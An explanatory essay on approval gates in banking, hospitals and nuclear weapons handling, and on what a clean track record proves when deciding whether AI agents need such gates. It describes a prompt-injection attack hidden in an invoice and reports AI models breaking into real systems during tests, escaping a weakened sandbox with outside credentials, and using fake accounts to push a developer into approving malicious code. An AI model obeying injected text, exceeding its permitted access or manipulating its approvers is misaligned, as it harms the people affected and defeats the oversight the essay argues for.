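# Why organisations keep approval gates on proven experts, and what that implies for AI agents

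## What is an approval gate, and which ones bind experts?

An approval gate is a point at which an action cannot go ahead until someone other than whoever proposed it has agreed. For example, in a bank's wire room, which sends large electronic payments, a senior employee who prepares a $4 million transfer cannot release it until a colleague has checked and approved it, even if the employee has made twenty years of faultless payments. Banks, hospitals, armed forces and operators of critical computer systems all use approval gates, and any organisation that gives work to AI software has to decide whether to put the software behind them too.

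US bank supervisors describe the wire-room procedure in *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an older page from the handbook that their joint council, the FFIEC, publishes for bank examiners. One employee keys in the order, and an "independent employee" at a second terminal verifies its accuracy and authorisation. Only then should the bank pass the order to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which moves the money. One reason for this care is that the payments are final. According to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a set of procedures for examiners from the agency that insures US bank deposits, payments over the Federal Reserve's Fedwire system settle immediately and irrevocably, and a single one can be as large as $999,999,999.99.

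### One payment, four jobs

The wire room follows the four-eyes rule, which banks also call maker-checker. One person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it, sometimes hours later. Dual control instead requires two people to act at the same time, as when a vault opens only with two keys held by different people.

Separation of duties is the wider idea of splitting a process so that nobody can both carry out and conceal a harmful act alone. Usually, different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, record what happened and check the record against the facts. Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to send the $4 million to a machinery supplier.

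| Job | Who does it for this payment | What that person could do with one more job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorising | An approver confirms that the customer ordered the payment, and releases it | With holding: approve a transfer to a private account and send it |
| Holding | A wire operator has the log-in that can set the money in motion | With recording: send the money and book it as something harmless |
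| Recording | Accounting staff, or software they oversee, enter the payment in the ledger | With reconciling: falsify an entry and sign off the comparison that should expose it |
| Reconciling | Another employee compares the ledger with the Federal Reserve's account of what left the bank | With authorising: approve a bad payment and explain away the query it raises |

The four-eyes rule only separates preparing a payment from releasing it. An employee who could also create users on the payment system could log in under two names and act as both maker and checker. The FDIC therefore has its examiners check that different staff set up access rights, originate payments and approve them. Administrators who add and delete users should not be able to send money, and nobody who sends wires should have more than one set of credentials. The bank should reconcile against records from a different system.

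Hospitals also distinguish between two ways a second person can check. In an independent double check, that person works out the answer without seeing the first person's result, while in a primed check they are told or shown the result first. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article in a US trade magazine on patient safety, makes a similar distinction and counts even suggesting what a colleague should find as priming. For example, a nurse who has drawn up insulin primes a colleague by asking, "Can you check this is eight units?" The nurse can avoid this by handing over the prescription and the syringe and asking only what dose each shows.

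By this standard, much of the four-eyes checking in banks is primed. The "independent employee" at the second terminal is a different person, but sees the order as the first employee typed it. The check becomes independent only if the second employee starts from the customer's own instruction or telephones the customer.

### What the rules require, and of whom

International rules for banks are loose. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* in 1998 and still lists it as current. The framework gives supervisors principles for judging a bank's internal controls across all its business, but exactly how they apply depends on "the nature, complexity and risks" of what the bank does.

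National guidance is more specific but still flexible. The FDIC does not expect its examiners to run every procedure at every bank, and where a bank has too few staff to separate duties fully, they look for compensating controls such as dual approvals. The FFIEC suggests that small banks rotate duties and have officers review certain orders. So the strict rule that stops the senior employee with the $4 million usually comes from the bank's own policy and the settings of its payment software. Those settings apply to a role and a log-in, regardless of the employee's reputation.

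The most general wording comes from computer security. US federal agencies and many companies build their own rules from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control AC-5 in revision 5, on separation of duties, an organisation must identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, then define access to its systems to match. NIST says the aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". One of its examples is that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions.

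Control AC-3(2) is a form of dual control, which NIST calls dual authorisation or two-person control: the system will not execute certain commands until two authorised people approve them. NIST defines the gate but leaves each organisation to choose which commands it covers, as it does with the duties in AC-5. The U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025), for example, list AC-5 for systems of moderate and high impact, meaning those where a security failure would do serious harm or worse, but not for low-impact systems.

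NIST advises organisations that use dual authorisation to consider rotating the approvers, since a fixed pair can more easily collude, and to weigh the danger of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Neither AC-5 nor AC-3(2) has an exemption for long service or a clean record. NIST's general rules on access cover "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users, so a program that submits payments for an employee already falls under them. For dual authorisation, NIST specifies two individuals.

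The strictest approval gates apply to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's instruction on nuclear surety, *DAFI91-101* (2020), requires that no lone individual have the chance to tamper with a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or one of its critical components. The Air Force calls this the two-person concept and the areas where it applies no-lone zones. The rule is meant to prevent "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", which covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. Both members of the team watch the work and must act at once to stop a wrong move. The second person approves the work by letting it continue, without signing anything.

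Personnel must report a violation whenever they find that somebody was alone in a no-lone zone and could have tampered with or damaged the weapon, even if nothing bad happened and the person has a spotless history. Expertise is a condition of joining the team. The U.S. Air Force wants both members to be experts, because a person who cannot recognise a mistake cannot check the other's work. Each member must be certified under a programme that screens people for reliability, have completed the training, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect act. A visitor without these qualifications may enter to do a specific job only under the escort of a full two-person team.

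There are few exceptions. The safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorise one. An emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon may also allow one, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. A third exception covers maintenance at missile launch control points once all critical components have been removed. Even then, two combination locks secure the entrance, and no one on the maintenance team knows both combinations.

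Hospitals apply a second check to some high-alert medicines, which are drugs that do serious harm when someone gives the wrong one or the wrong dose. David U (2003), in *Medication Safety Alerts*, urged hospital pharmacists to make every effort to double-check insulin, opiates and chemotherapy, citing many reports of mix-ups and wrong doses. On the wards, a double check usually means that two nurses check the drug at the bedside or in the medicine room. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit that has promoted double checks, does not consider them appropriate for all high-alert medicines, according to ECRI (2021), the patient-safety organisation with which it is affiliated. Each hospital draws up its own list of drugs that need the check, and the requirement applies to every nurse, however experienced.

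In surgery, the gate applies to the whole team. Before the first incision, everyone in the operating theatre stops and together confirms the patient's identity, the operation and the site on the body. Even the most experienced surgeon in the hospital has to wait for the answers, and a nurse who doubts the side can hold up the operation until the team has settled it. The pause is meant to catch mistakes that surgical skill does not prevent, such as a scan hung the wrong way round, rather than to judge how well the surgeon operates.

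### Permanent and probationary gates

Organisations relax or remove many gates as people prove themselves. Trainee surgeons operate under supervision. A newly appointed surgeon, though fully qualified, often performs their first operations under proctoring, where an experienced colleague observes and reports to the hospital. After enough satisfactory cases, the hospital lets the surgeon work unobserved. In banking, the FDIC lists dollar limits for staff who enter or approve payments as one type of control, and a bank can raise an employee's limit as the employee gains experience.

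These gates are probationary, meaning the organisation lifts them once a person has shown competence. A permanent gate binds everyone in a role, whatever their record. Only permanent gates support the claim that organisations check their experts regardless of track record, so a proctored surgeon is not evidence for it. A gate is probationary if a good record, such as twenty good operations or a year without incident, would end it, and permanent if only a change of job or a change of rule would.

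The same person often meets both kinds of gate on the same day. A surgeon whose proctoring ended last spring still stops for the pause before incision. A bank employee whose limit has risen from $100,000 to $5 million can now prepare the machinery payment but still cannot release it. The U.S. Air Force's two-person concept for nuclear weapons includes a restriction that experience can lift. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team with each other. Full certification removes that restriction but not the two-person concept itself. An interim-certified pilot also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may, and that the Air Force accepts one trusted person alone when the aircraft has only one seat.

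Permanent gates can still have exceptions. Small banks use only partial separation of duties, hospitals leave most drugs off the list, and NIST provides for overriding access controls when, for example, human life is threatened, as long as the system records the override. These exceptions depend mostly on circumstances, such as the size of the staff, the danger of the drug or the urgency of the moment, and seldom on the person's record.

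So when someone proposes to remove a gate from an AI agent that has performed well, the first question is whether the gate is probationary or permanent. Ten thousand correct payments are a direct argument for lifting a probationary gate, but they may be irrelevant to a permanent one, depending on what that gate is for.

### What the gates are for

Approval gates have four main purposes. They deter fraud, because a dishonest employee has to recruit an accomplice or get a false transaction past a colleague. They catch errors, because a second person may notice a wrong account number or a tenfold overdose that the first one missed, though how often this happens has to be measured. They help establish who proposed, approved and carried out an action. They also help an organisation defend itself legally, because a bank or hospital can show a regulator or court that it obtained a required approval,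 though how much protection this gives depends on the law.

Most gates serve several of these purposes at once, and the people who write a rule do not always have the same purpose in mind as those who work under it. NIST justifies dual authorisation by the risk from insiders and does not mention honest mistakes. The FFIEC has the second employee verify accuracy as well as authorisation, so the check covers both error and fraud. *Independent Double Checks*, an article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that many practitioners on hospital wards see the double check mainly as a way to share responsibility for safe medication use, which is closer to attribution than to catching errors.

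A gate can serve one purpose well and another badly. Two colleagues who trust each other completely and sign whatever the other puts in front of them will produce a perfect record of who approved what, but they will catch very few errors. Anyone deciding whether to keep or remove a gate therefore has to consider each purpose separately.

### How an AI agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions, over many steps, towards a goal it was given. If the goal is to pay this week's invoices, the model receives that goal as text, along with a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that submits payments. It outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The approval gate belongs in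 that surrounding software. The organisation marks certain tools, or payments above a certain sum, as needing consent. When the model requests one of these, the software holds the request and shows a person the proposed action, such as a $4 million payment to a particular supplier's account. If the person approves, the tool runs. If not, the software adds the refusal to the text and the agent continues from there. Some organisations only instruct the model to request approval before it pays, which is weaker because nothing stops the payment if the model fails to do so. In the wire room's terms, the agent is the maker and the person is the checker, and the check is primed because the person sees the agent's proposal first.

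Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI agent reads, which the agent then obeys as if it were an instruction. It works because the user's instructions, the contents of files and the results of tools all reach the model as one run of text, with no marking that reliably separates instructions from other material. A thief who wants the $4 million could send an invoice with an extra line in white letters on a white background, directing whoever processes it to pay a different account and leave the change out of any summary. A clerk looking at the page would see nothing unusual, but an agent that extracts the file's text would read the line and might then submit a well-formed request, under a valid log-in, to pay the thief's account. An approver who checks only the amount and the supplier's name will find both correct. To catch the fraud, the approver has to compare the account number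 with the one the bank already has on file.

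## What does a good track record prove, for a person or an AI agent?

Suppose the senior employee in the wire room has prepared 10,000 payments, about a year's work at 40 a day, and none has gone to the wrong account or for the wrong amount. The employee is clearly careful, and the next payment is unlikely to go wrong. But whether the bank should let the employee release payments alone depends on how low a failure rate 10,000 correct payments can establish, and on whether the work would stay as good without the approval gate.

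### What 10,000 clean payments can establish

A clean record puts an upper bound on the plausible failure rate, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If every payment has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the bound at the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

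For 10,000 payments the bound is 0.03%. At that rate the next 200,000 payments, a year's work for twenty such employees, would include about 60 failures.

| Payments without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in the next 200,000 at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.2 |

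The employee would need 300 years to reach the last row.

Doctors use the same rule. *How to do it*, an article on difficult thyroid operations, applies it to a new senior surgeon who has to warn patients about serious complications that none of the surgeon's patients has had yet. After 60 operations without such a complication, the surgeon can only tell the next patient that the risk is probably below 5%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug safety specialists, regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. The review also gives the objection that the rule can make some unseen side effects look more common than they are.

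That objection applies to the wire room too. Sixty failures is the worst plausible case given the record, and the likely number is lower. An 18th-century formula by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a middle estimate by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,002, or about 20 failures in the next 200,000. A bank with good figures on similar employees could start from those instead, and might reasonably expect even fewer failures.

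All of this assumes that the bank would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked when a study reports no harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. A customer will complain about a missing $4 million but may never spot a $40 fee paid twice, and a competent fraudster tries to keep the theft out of the record. If only half of all failures come to light, the ceiling doubles to 0.06%, or 120 failures in 200,000.

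AI developers have the same difficulty with their own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, searched for cases where a model had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read and did, and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

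### Rare, very large losses

A clean record is weakest as evidence about very rare, very large losses. The average loss per payment is the failure rate multiplied by the loss from each failure. If a bad $4 million payment loses the whole sum, a failure rate of 0.03% costs the bank an average of $1,200 per payment, while a rate of one in a million costs it $4. Ten thousand clean payments are consistent with either rate, so the bank can't tell from them whether a check that takes $5 of a colleague's time is worth having.

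Few of the 10,000 payments will have been large, either. If only 30 were for more than $1 million, the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 10% on the failure rate for payments of that size. That ceiling is too high for typing errors, because copying an account number takes the same care whatever the amount, so the small payments should count as evidence about the large ones. They are much weaker evidence about fraud, since someone who would never steal $500 might be tempted by $4 million.

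Dishonesty also breaks the assumption that each payment is a separate trial. A person who steals from an employer may do it once, after thousands of honest payments, some of them made to build up trust. If the bank wants to know whether this employee would take $4 million if no one were watching, a year of observed payments may contain no relevant trials.

### A record earned under the gate

A colleague checked all 10,000 payments before they left the bank. Any mistake the colleague caught never became a failed payment, so the clean record reflects both people's work and overstates the employee's own accuracy.

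The size of this effect depends on how good the checker is. If the colleague catches nine mistakes in ten, only a tenth of the employee's mistakes get through, so a ceiling of 0.03% on failed payments means a ceiling of 0.3% on the employee's own mistakes. Without the gate, the next 200,000 payments could include 600 failures instead of 60. More generally, if the checker catches a fraction c of mistakes, the ceiling on the employee's own error rate is 3/(n(1 − c)). This ceiling rises as the checker improves, so the bank can learn less about the employee from finished payments.

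The bank can correct for some of this by counting the payments that the checker sent back. But the system doesn't record mistakes that the checker raises in person, for example by asking "is that the right account?" And if the checker sent nothing back, that could mean either that they read every payment and found no mistakes or that they approved everything unread.

The gate may also change how the employee behaves. Someone who expects a colleague to check their work has less reason to attempt fraud, so years of honesty under the gate are weak evidence of how they would behave without it. But some people take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, and they might do better alone. A bank cannot tell which effect is larger from payments made under the gate.

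The arithmetic is the same for an AI agent, but the organisation can keep better records. The approval software can log what the agent first proposed and what the approver changed or refused, so the organisation can score the agent's proposals directly. The organisation can also run the agent without a gate on copies of last year's invoices, using a payment tool that moves no money.

Like approvers, other safeguards can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Anthropic sells its strongest model as Fable, which is generally available, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply for it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that screening software in Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and that another model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers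 instead. A security firm's log of Fable's work may therefore include answers from Opus, and the firm cannot tell from it how Fable would have handled the blocked requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but Fable 5.2 now answers some kinds of request that Fable 5.1 had no record of handling. An agent that pays invoices would rarely trigger these blocks, but its record could similarly depend on a spending limit or a fraud filter.

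### Conditions the record leaves out

Ten thousand ordinary payments are evidence of how a bank employee performs on ordinary days, but they may include none made after three hours' sleep, while coming down with flu or just after receiving a creditor's demand. Long service doesn't prove reliability either, since an employee with twenty years at the bank has also had time to learn which checks colleagues skip. A permanent approval gate means the bank doesn't have to detect bad days in advance, which it could rarely do because people hide debts and come to work tired.

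AI agents do not get tired or fall into debt, but their conditions also change, sometimes without anyone noticing. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected the model to the open internet, so some of the systems it attacked were real. The relevant failure rate is how often a model in that situation broke into a real system. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives a rate of about one in 120 million, which is nearly meaningless because it also counts transcripts where the model was not in that situation. Anthropic's first-stage scan found signs of internet access, such as a web address, in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and all four incidents came from tests built by a single outside partner.

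A good track record also doesn't protect against a stolen log-in. The record belongs to the employee, but the payment system identifies only the account, so a thief with the password gets whatever freedom the bank has granted it. If most accounts need a second approval and one does not, thieves have more reason to target that one. Exempting an employee for good conduct therefore puts them at greater risk, however honest they are.

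An outsider can misuse an AI agent without a password, because prompt injection can work through any document the agent reads. Processing 10,000 genuine invoices does not test the agent against this. Even testing it on random attacks can understate the risk, because attackers choose what they send. If one wording in 10,000 would fool the agent, a random sample of wordings would suggest a failure rate of 0.01%. But an attacker can try wordings until one works and then send that one every time, so the bank's actual failure rate could be close to 100%.

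### Exempting people one by one

A bank could try to account for all this and still exempt its best employees individually. It would have to decide what counts as a clean record, estimate how much better the approval gate had made each record look, watch for changes in the person's circumstances, and withdraw the exemption when they changed. It would have to do this for every employee and explain the result to those who did not qualify.

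Exempting some employees would also make approval more awkward for the rest. Asking a colleague to approve a payment carries no insult when everyone has to do it, but if some people were exempt, each request would remind the others that the bank trusts them less. Withdrawing an exemption would come close to an accusation, so managers would be slow to do it, particularly to a senior employee going through a divorce or an illness, which may be just when approval matters most.

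An organisation can suspend an AI agent's permissions in seconds, without hurting anyone's pride. But it still needs to document which model version, instructions and tools produced each track record, and to notice when any of these changes.

### The case for trusting a good record

There is also a strong case for checking the veteran less. Ignoring 10,000 clean payments throws away good evidence and takes up skilled people's time. Suppose each check takes five minutes, a new recruit gets one payment in 100 wrong and the veteran gets one in 10,000 wrong. Even if the checker misses nothing, the bank spends about eight hours checking for each of the recruit's mistakes it catches, and more than 800 hours for each of the veteran's. The checker also has to be an expert, or the check is worth little. A rule that treats the two employees alike spends as much time on the veteran's payments as on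 the recruit's, even though an hour spent checking the recruit's would find a hundred times as many mistakes.

This argument works for small payments. A $1,000 payment can lose $1,000 at most, so at the error-rate ceiling of 0.03% the average loss is 30 cents. Even if the approval gate has made the error rate look ten times lower than it is, the average loss is only $3, while five minutes of a colleague's time at $60 an hour costs $5. As far as mistakes go, the clean record therefore justifies no longer checking the veteran's payments of this size. For a $4 million payment, the same corrected ceiling gives an average loss of $12,000, and the record doesn't show that the true figure is lower. A spending limit that rises with experience but never disappears fits this arithmetic quite well, and banks already use such limits.

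The argument is weaker where the bank keeps the gate for some reason other than catching mistakes. Hours of checking per mistake caught is a poor measure of protection against fraud or a stolen log-in, because if the gate deters people from trying, there is nothing to catch. Checking a random one in twenty of the veteran's small payments would take a twentieth of the time, keep producing new evidence and leave the veteran unsure which payments a colleague will see. Random checks would be a bad way to handle large wires, since most would go out unchecked and the bank could not call them back.

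AI agents make the complaint about wasted time more pressing. An agent might prepare 10,000 payments in a day, and one person would need about 20 working weeks to check them at five minutes each. A bank that insists on a person reading every payment either loses most of the benefit of using an agent or ends up with approvers who do not read. So the bank has good reason to look for evidence that would let it check less, and in one respect it can get much better evidence about an agent than about any employee.

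### One version, thousands of trials

An organisation can test an AI agent on the same cleverly forged invoice a thousand times, restarting it each time with the same model, instructions and tools and no memory of earlier attempts. An employee would remember the invoice, so repeating the test would not show how they respond to it when it is new to them. The organisation can also choose the agent's test cases instead of waiting years for a rare one. If the agent rejects all 30,000 forged invoices in a varied set, the ceiling on its failure rate against similar forgeries is 0.01%.

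Repetition also exposes behaviour that a single trial would probably miss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run, and about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong in three. Approval gates were among the model's targets. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving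 malicious code.

However, if the agent does much the same thing each time it sees a given invoice, 10,000 results from a thousand runs on each of ten invoices are evidence about only ten invoices. For a new invoice, the relevant n is closer to ten than to 10,000, and the rule of three is of little use with so small an n. Testers therefore need a variety of invoices as well as many runs, but they can only include the kinds of forgery they have thought of.

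### New versions, new tools and shared faults

Test results apply to what the organisation tested. An employee has the same habits after a holiday, but an upgrade can replace an AI agent's model with a different one that has nearly the same name. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, reported the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

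Behaviour can differ greatly between versions of a model. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain what a model does. Mythos 5 used log-in credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, as Pogorelec reports, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, a separate model in the Claude range. This behaviour matters for approval gates because a payment agent that picked up an approver's credentials could approve its own payments. The weakened sandbox gave the models unusual opportunities, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would do this while paying invoices.

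This upgrade was an improvement, but a bank relying on its experience with Mythos 5 would have been wrong about Mythos 5.2 by a factor of more than twelve, and only tests of the new version could have revealed the error. The next change could just as easily make the model worse. The improvement itself is somewhat uncertain, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

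Outside testers also have to start again with each version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Two months later it published a separate assessment of Mythos 5.2, with observations dating from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR (2026) describes the snapshot it tested as an early one, so two tests of "Mythos 5.2" may not be tests of exactly the same model.

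An organisation can avoid some of this by staying on one version of the model for as long as the provider offers it. But its earlier tests may still stop applying if it changes the agent's instructions or tools. Adding an instruction to clear urgent invoices first, for example, may change which payments the agent queries. If an agent that could pay only known accounts gets a tool for adding suppliers, it can create an account and then pay it. That would be like giving one employee in the bank's wire room both jobs, and the agent's record of paying known accounts isn't evidence of how it would handle the two combined.

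An organisation can proctor an AI agent much as a hospital proctors a new surgeon, by restoring the probationary gates whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change and lifting them after enough clean work. This can be quick for an agent that handles thousands of payments a day. The old version's record still has some value, since successive models usually have much in common, but like a reference from a previous employer, it is weaker evidence than a record in the current job.

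Ten copies of an AI agent share the same weaknesses, whereas ten human clerks have different ones. A bank can therefore pool the copies' records when testing them: ten copies with 1,000 clean payments each provide as much evidence as one copy with 10,000. But the copies can also fail together. Suppose a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading the new one. If the clerks work independently, the chance that all ten misread it is one in a hundred billion billion. For ten copies of an agent with the same instructions, it could be close to 1%. A bank using the copies might make the same number of bad payments on average as one using clerks, but it could make a year's worth in one afternoon, before anyone saw the first complaint.

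AI products with different names can run on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. A company that used one to prepare payments and the other to look for fraud could find that both had the same blind spot.

### How far METR trusted Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has used the record of earlier models to argue that newer ones are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Other claims rest on the company's tests, its training methods and its monitoring of how staff use the models. Anthropic lists as a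 limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would weaken any argument based on earlier models. The report covers models as they stood in mid-July, before Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

Three METR researchers examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought less of its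 monitoring than they would have from the public evidence alone.

The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these points. If a company's tests would look much the same whether the risk was high or low, even many good results are weak evidence. The drug-trial guide's question about how thoroughly the investigators looked applies here too. Nobody can use the rule of three to calculate a ceiling on the failure rate without knowing what share of failures would have been detected.

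METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers were assessing catastrophic risk, and an agent that is safe in that sense could still send a supplier's money to the wrong account.

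Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic does carry over to ordinary gates, however, because it is temporary. Limited ability is a good reason to worry less about the present model, but not about its successor. A bank that skips a check because its agent cannot do much damage will have to review that decision at every upgrade.

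## Do gates stop fraud by trusted employees?

A clean record is weak evidence that an employee wouldn't steal $4 million if nobody were watching, but a bank can make the theft harder without knowing whether the employee would attempt it. Approval gates work well against one person acting alone but are much less reliable against two people who both gain from the fraud.

### Prevention and deterrence

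A gate can prevent fraud by denying any one person the means to commit it alone. The senior employee in the wire room can prepare a payment to a private account, but the software requires a different log-in to release it. This works regardless of how much the employee wants the money or fears prison.

A gate can also deter fraud. An employee may not attempt a false payment if they fear that the approver would spot it, or would report them for asking for help with it.

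A bank can test whether a gate prevents fraud by trying to release a payment with only one log-in. Deterrence is harder to test because it depends on what staff believe. Approvers who sign everything unread may still deter theft until their colleagues notice that they aren't checking.

Deterrence also weakens as the amount an employee could steal grows. Suppose an approver would spot only one false payment in ten, and an employee who was caught would lose $500,000 in future earnings. Stealing $20,000 would bring an average gain of $18,000 and an average loss of $50,000, so an employee who compared the two would not steal it. For $4 million, the average gain is $3.6 million and the average loss is still $50,000. Careless checking may therefore be enough to protect small payments, but for the largest ones the bank needs a system that one person cannot get past.

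Needing an accomplice is a weaker protection than it looks on paper, because a thief can choose whom to approach and one colleague can talk another into stealing. If one employee in 100 would steal given the chance, both people will be willing in only one pair in 10,000, but this assumes that the bank picks approvers at random and that the two decide independently.

### What fraud investigators report

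The largest collection of cases is in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The ACFE asked members to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries and territories.

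Most of the perpetrators would have looked trustworthy beforehand. As far as the investigators knew, 88% had never been charged with or convicted of fraud. Employers had never disciplined 85% for it. The median loss was higher when the perpetrator had worked for the organisation longer and when more people took part in the fraud.

| Cases in the ACFE survey | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
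| Under 1 year's service | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| One perpetrator | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two perpetrators | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

A clean record can still be useful evidence despite the 88% figure. About 4% of the perpetrators had a previous fraud conviction. If 1% of all employees had one (an invented figure, since the survey covers only perpetrators), such convictions would be four times as common among the perpetrators as in the workforce, so having one would be a warning sign. But a bank that exempted everyone without a fraud conviction from its gates would still have exempted nearly all of these perpetrators.

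The figures on length of service show that fraud by long-serving employees tends to cause larger losses, but they don't show that these employees are more likely to steal, either. More than half of the perpetrators had worked for the organisation for five years or less, but working out the risk would require knowing how many honest employees had served as long. The comparison of losses by length of service also doesn't adjust for seniority, which tends to come with long service and bring access to larger sums. Median losses were $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives.

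Investigators blamed a lack of internal controls for 33% of the cases and an override of existing controls for 19%. They attributed another 18% mainly to a lack of management review. They made these judgements after the event, when almost any fraud can look like the result of a missing control. Still, the 19% is a warning that a gate gives no protection if a senior person can tell staff to bypass it.

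ACFE also compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Where managers reviewed transactions and accounts, the median loss was $84,000, against $186,000 where they didn't, and the typical fraud lasted 10 months instead of 18. But the two groups may differ in many other ways. For example, larger organisations were more likely to have management review (79%, against 41% of those with fewer than 100 employees). The 18 controls did not include separation of duties or dual approval, so the survey does not directly measure how well the four-eyes rule works.

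More fundamentally, the survey can describe frauds that got past an organisation's defences, but it can't count those the defences stopped. If a gate stops a fraud completely, investigators have no case to report. The survey also misses undiscovered frauds, and it leaves out many small ones because it asks for each investigator's largest case.

ACFE suggests that frauds with more perpetrators cause larger losses partly because accomplices can bypass controls together. That fits the idea that separation of duties limits how much one person can steal alone, but it may also be that large frauds require more people. Two or more people colluded in 49% of the cases.

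The survey gives some support to the idea that colleagues deter fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and 55% of those tips came from employees. An approver who notices something odd can therefore still help by reporting it, even after letting the payment through.

### Barings: one person with both jobs

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because it had let one employee both trade and keep the records of his trades. Nick Leeson went to Singapore in 1992 to run settlement for the bank's new futures business there. Settlement staff confirm trades, pay what the bank owes and enter the results in its books. Leeson soon began trading on the exchange as well, and he kept control of settlement.

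In July 1992 Leeson's office in Singapore opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for minor trading errors. Leeson had the account left out of most of the reports sent to London. He used it to hide losing trades, while the accounts that staff in London could see showed profits. The hidden losses were about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million by the end of 1994.

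A futures exchange demands cash deposits, called margin, as a position loses money, so Leeson had to keep asking London for funds. He said many of the requests were for clients, and London sent the money without matching it to real client positions. An independent reviewer who compared the exchange's demands with Barings' own records would have had a good chance of finding the account.

The bank's internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and reported that Leeson had too much power because he ran both trading and settlement. They recommended that he give up his settlement duties, but the bank did not make the change in time. He had become a star by reporting profits that he had falsified.

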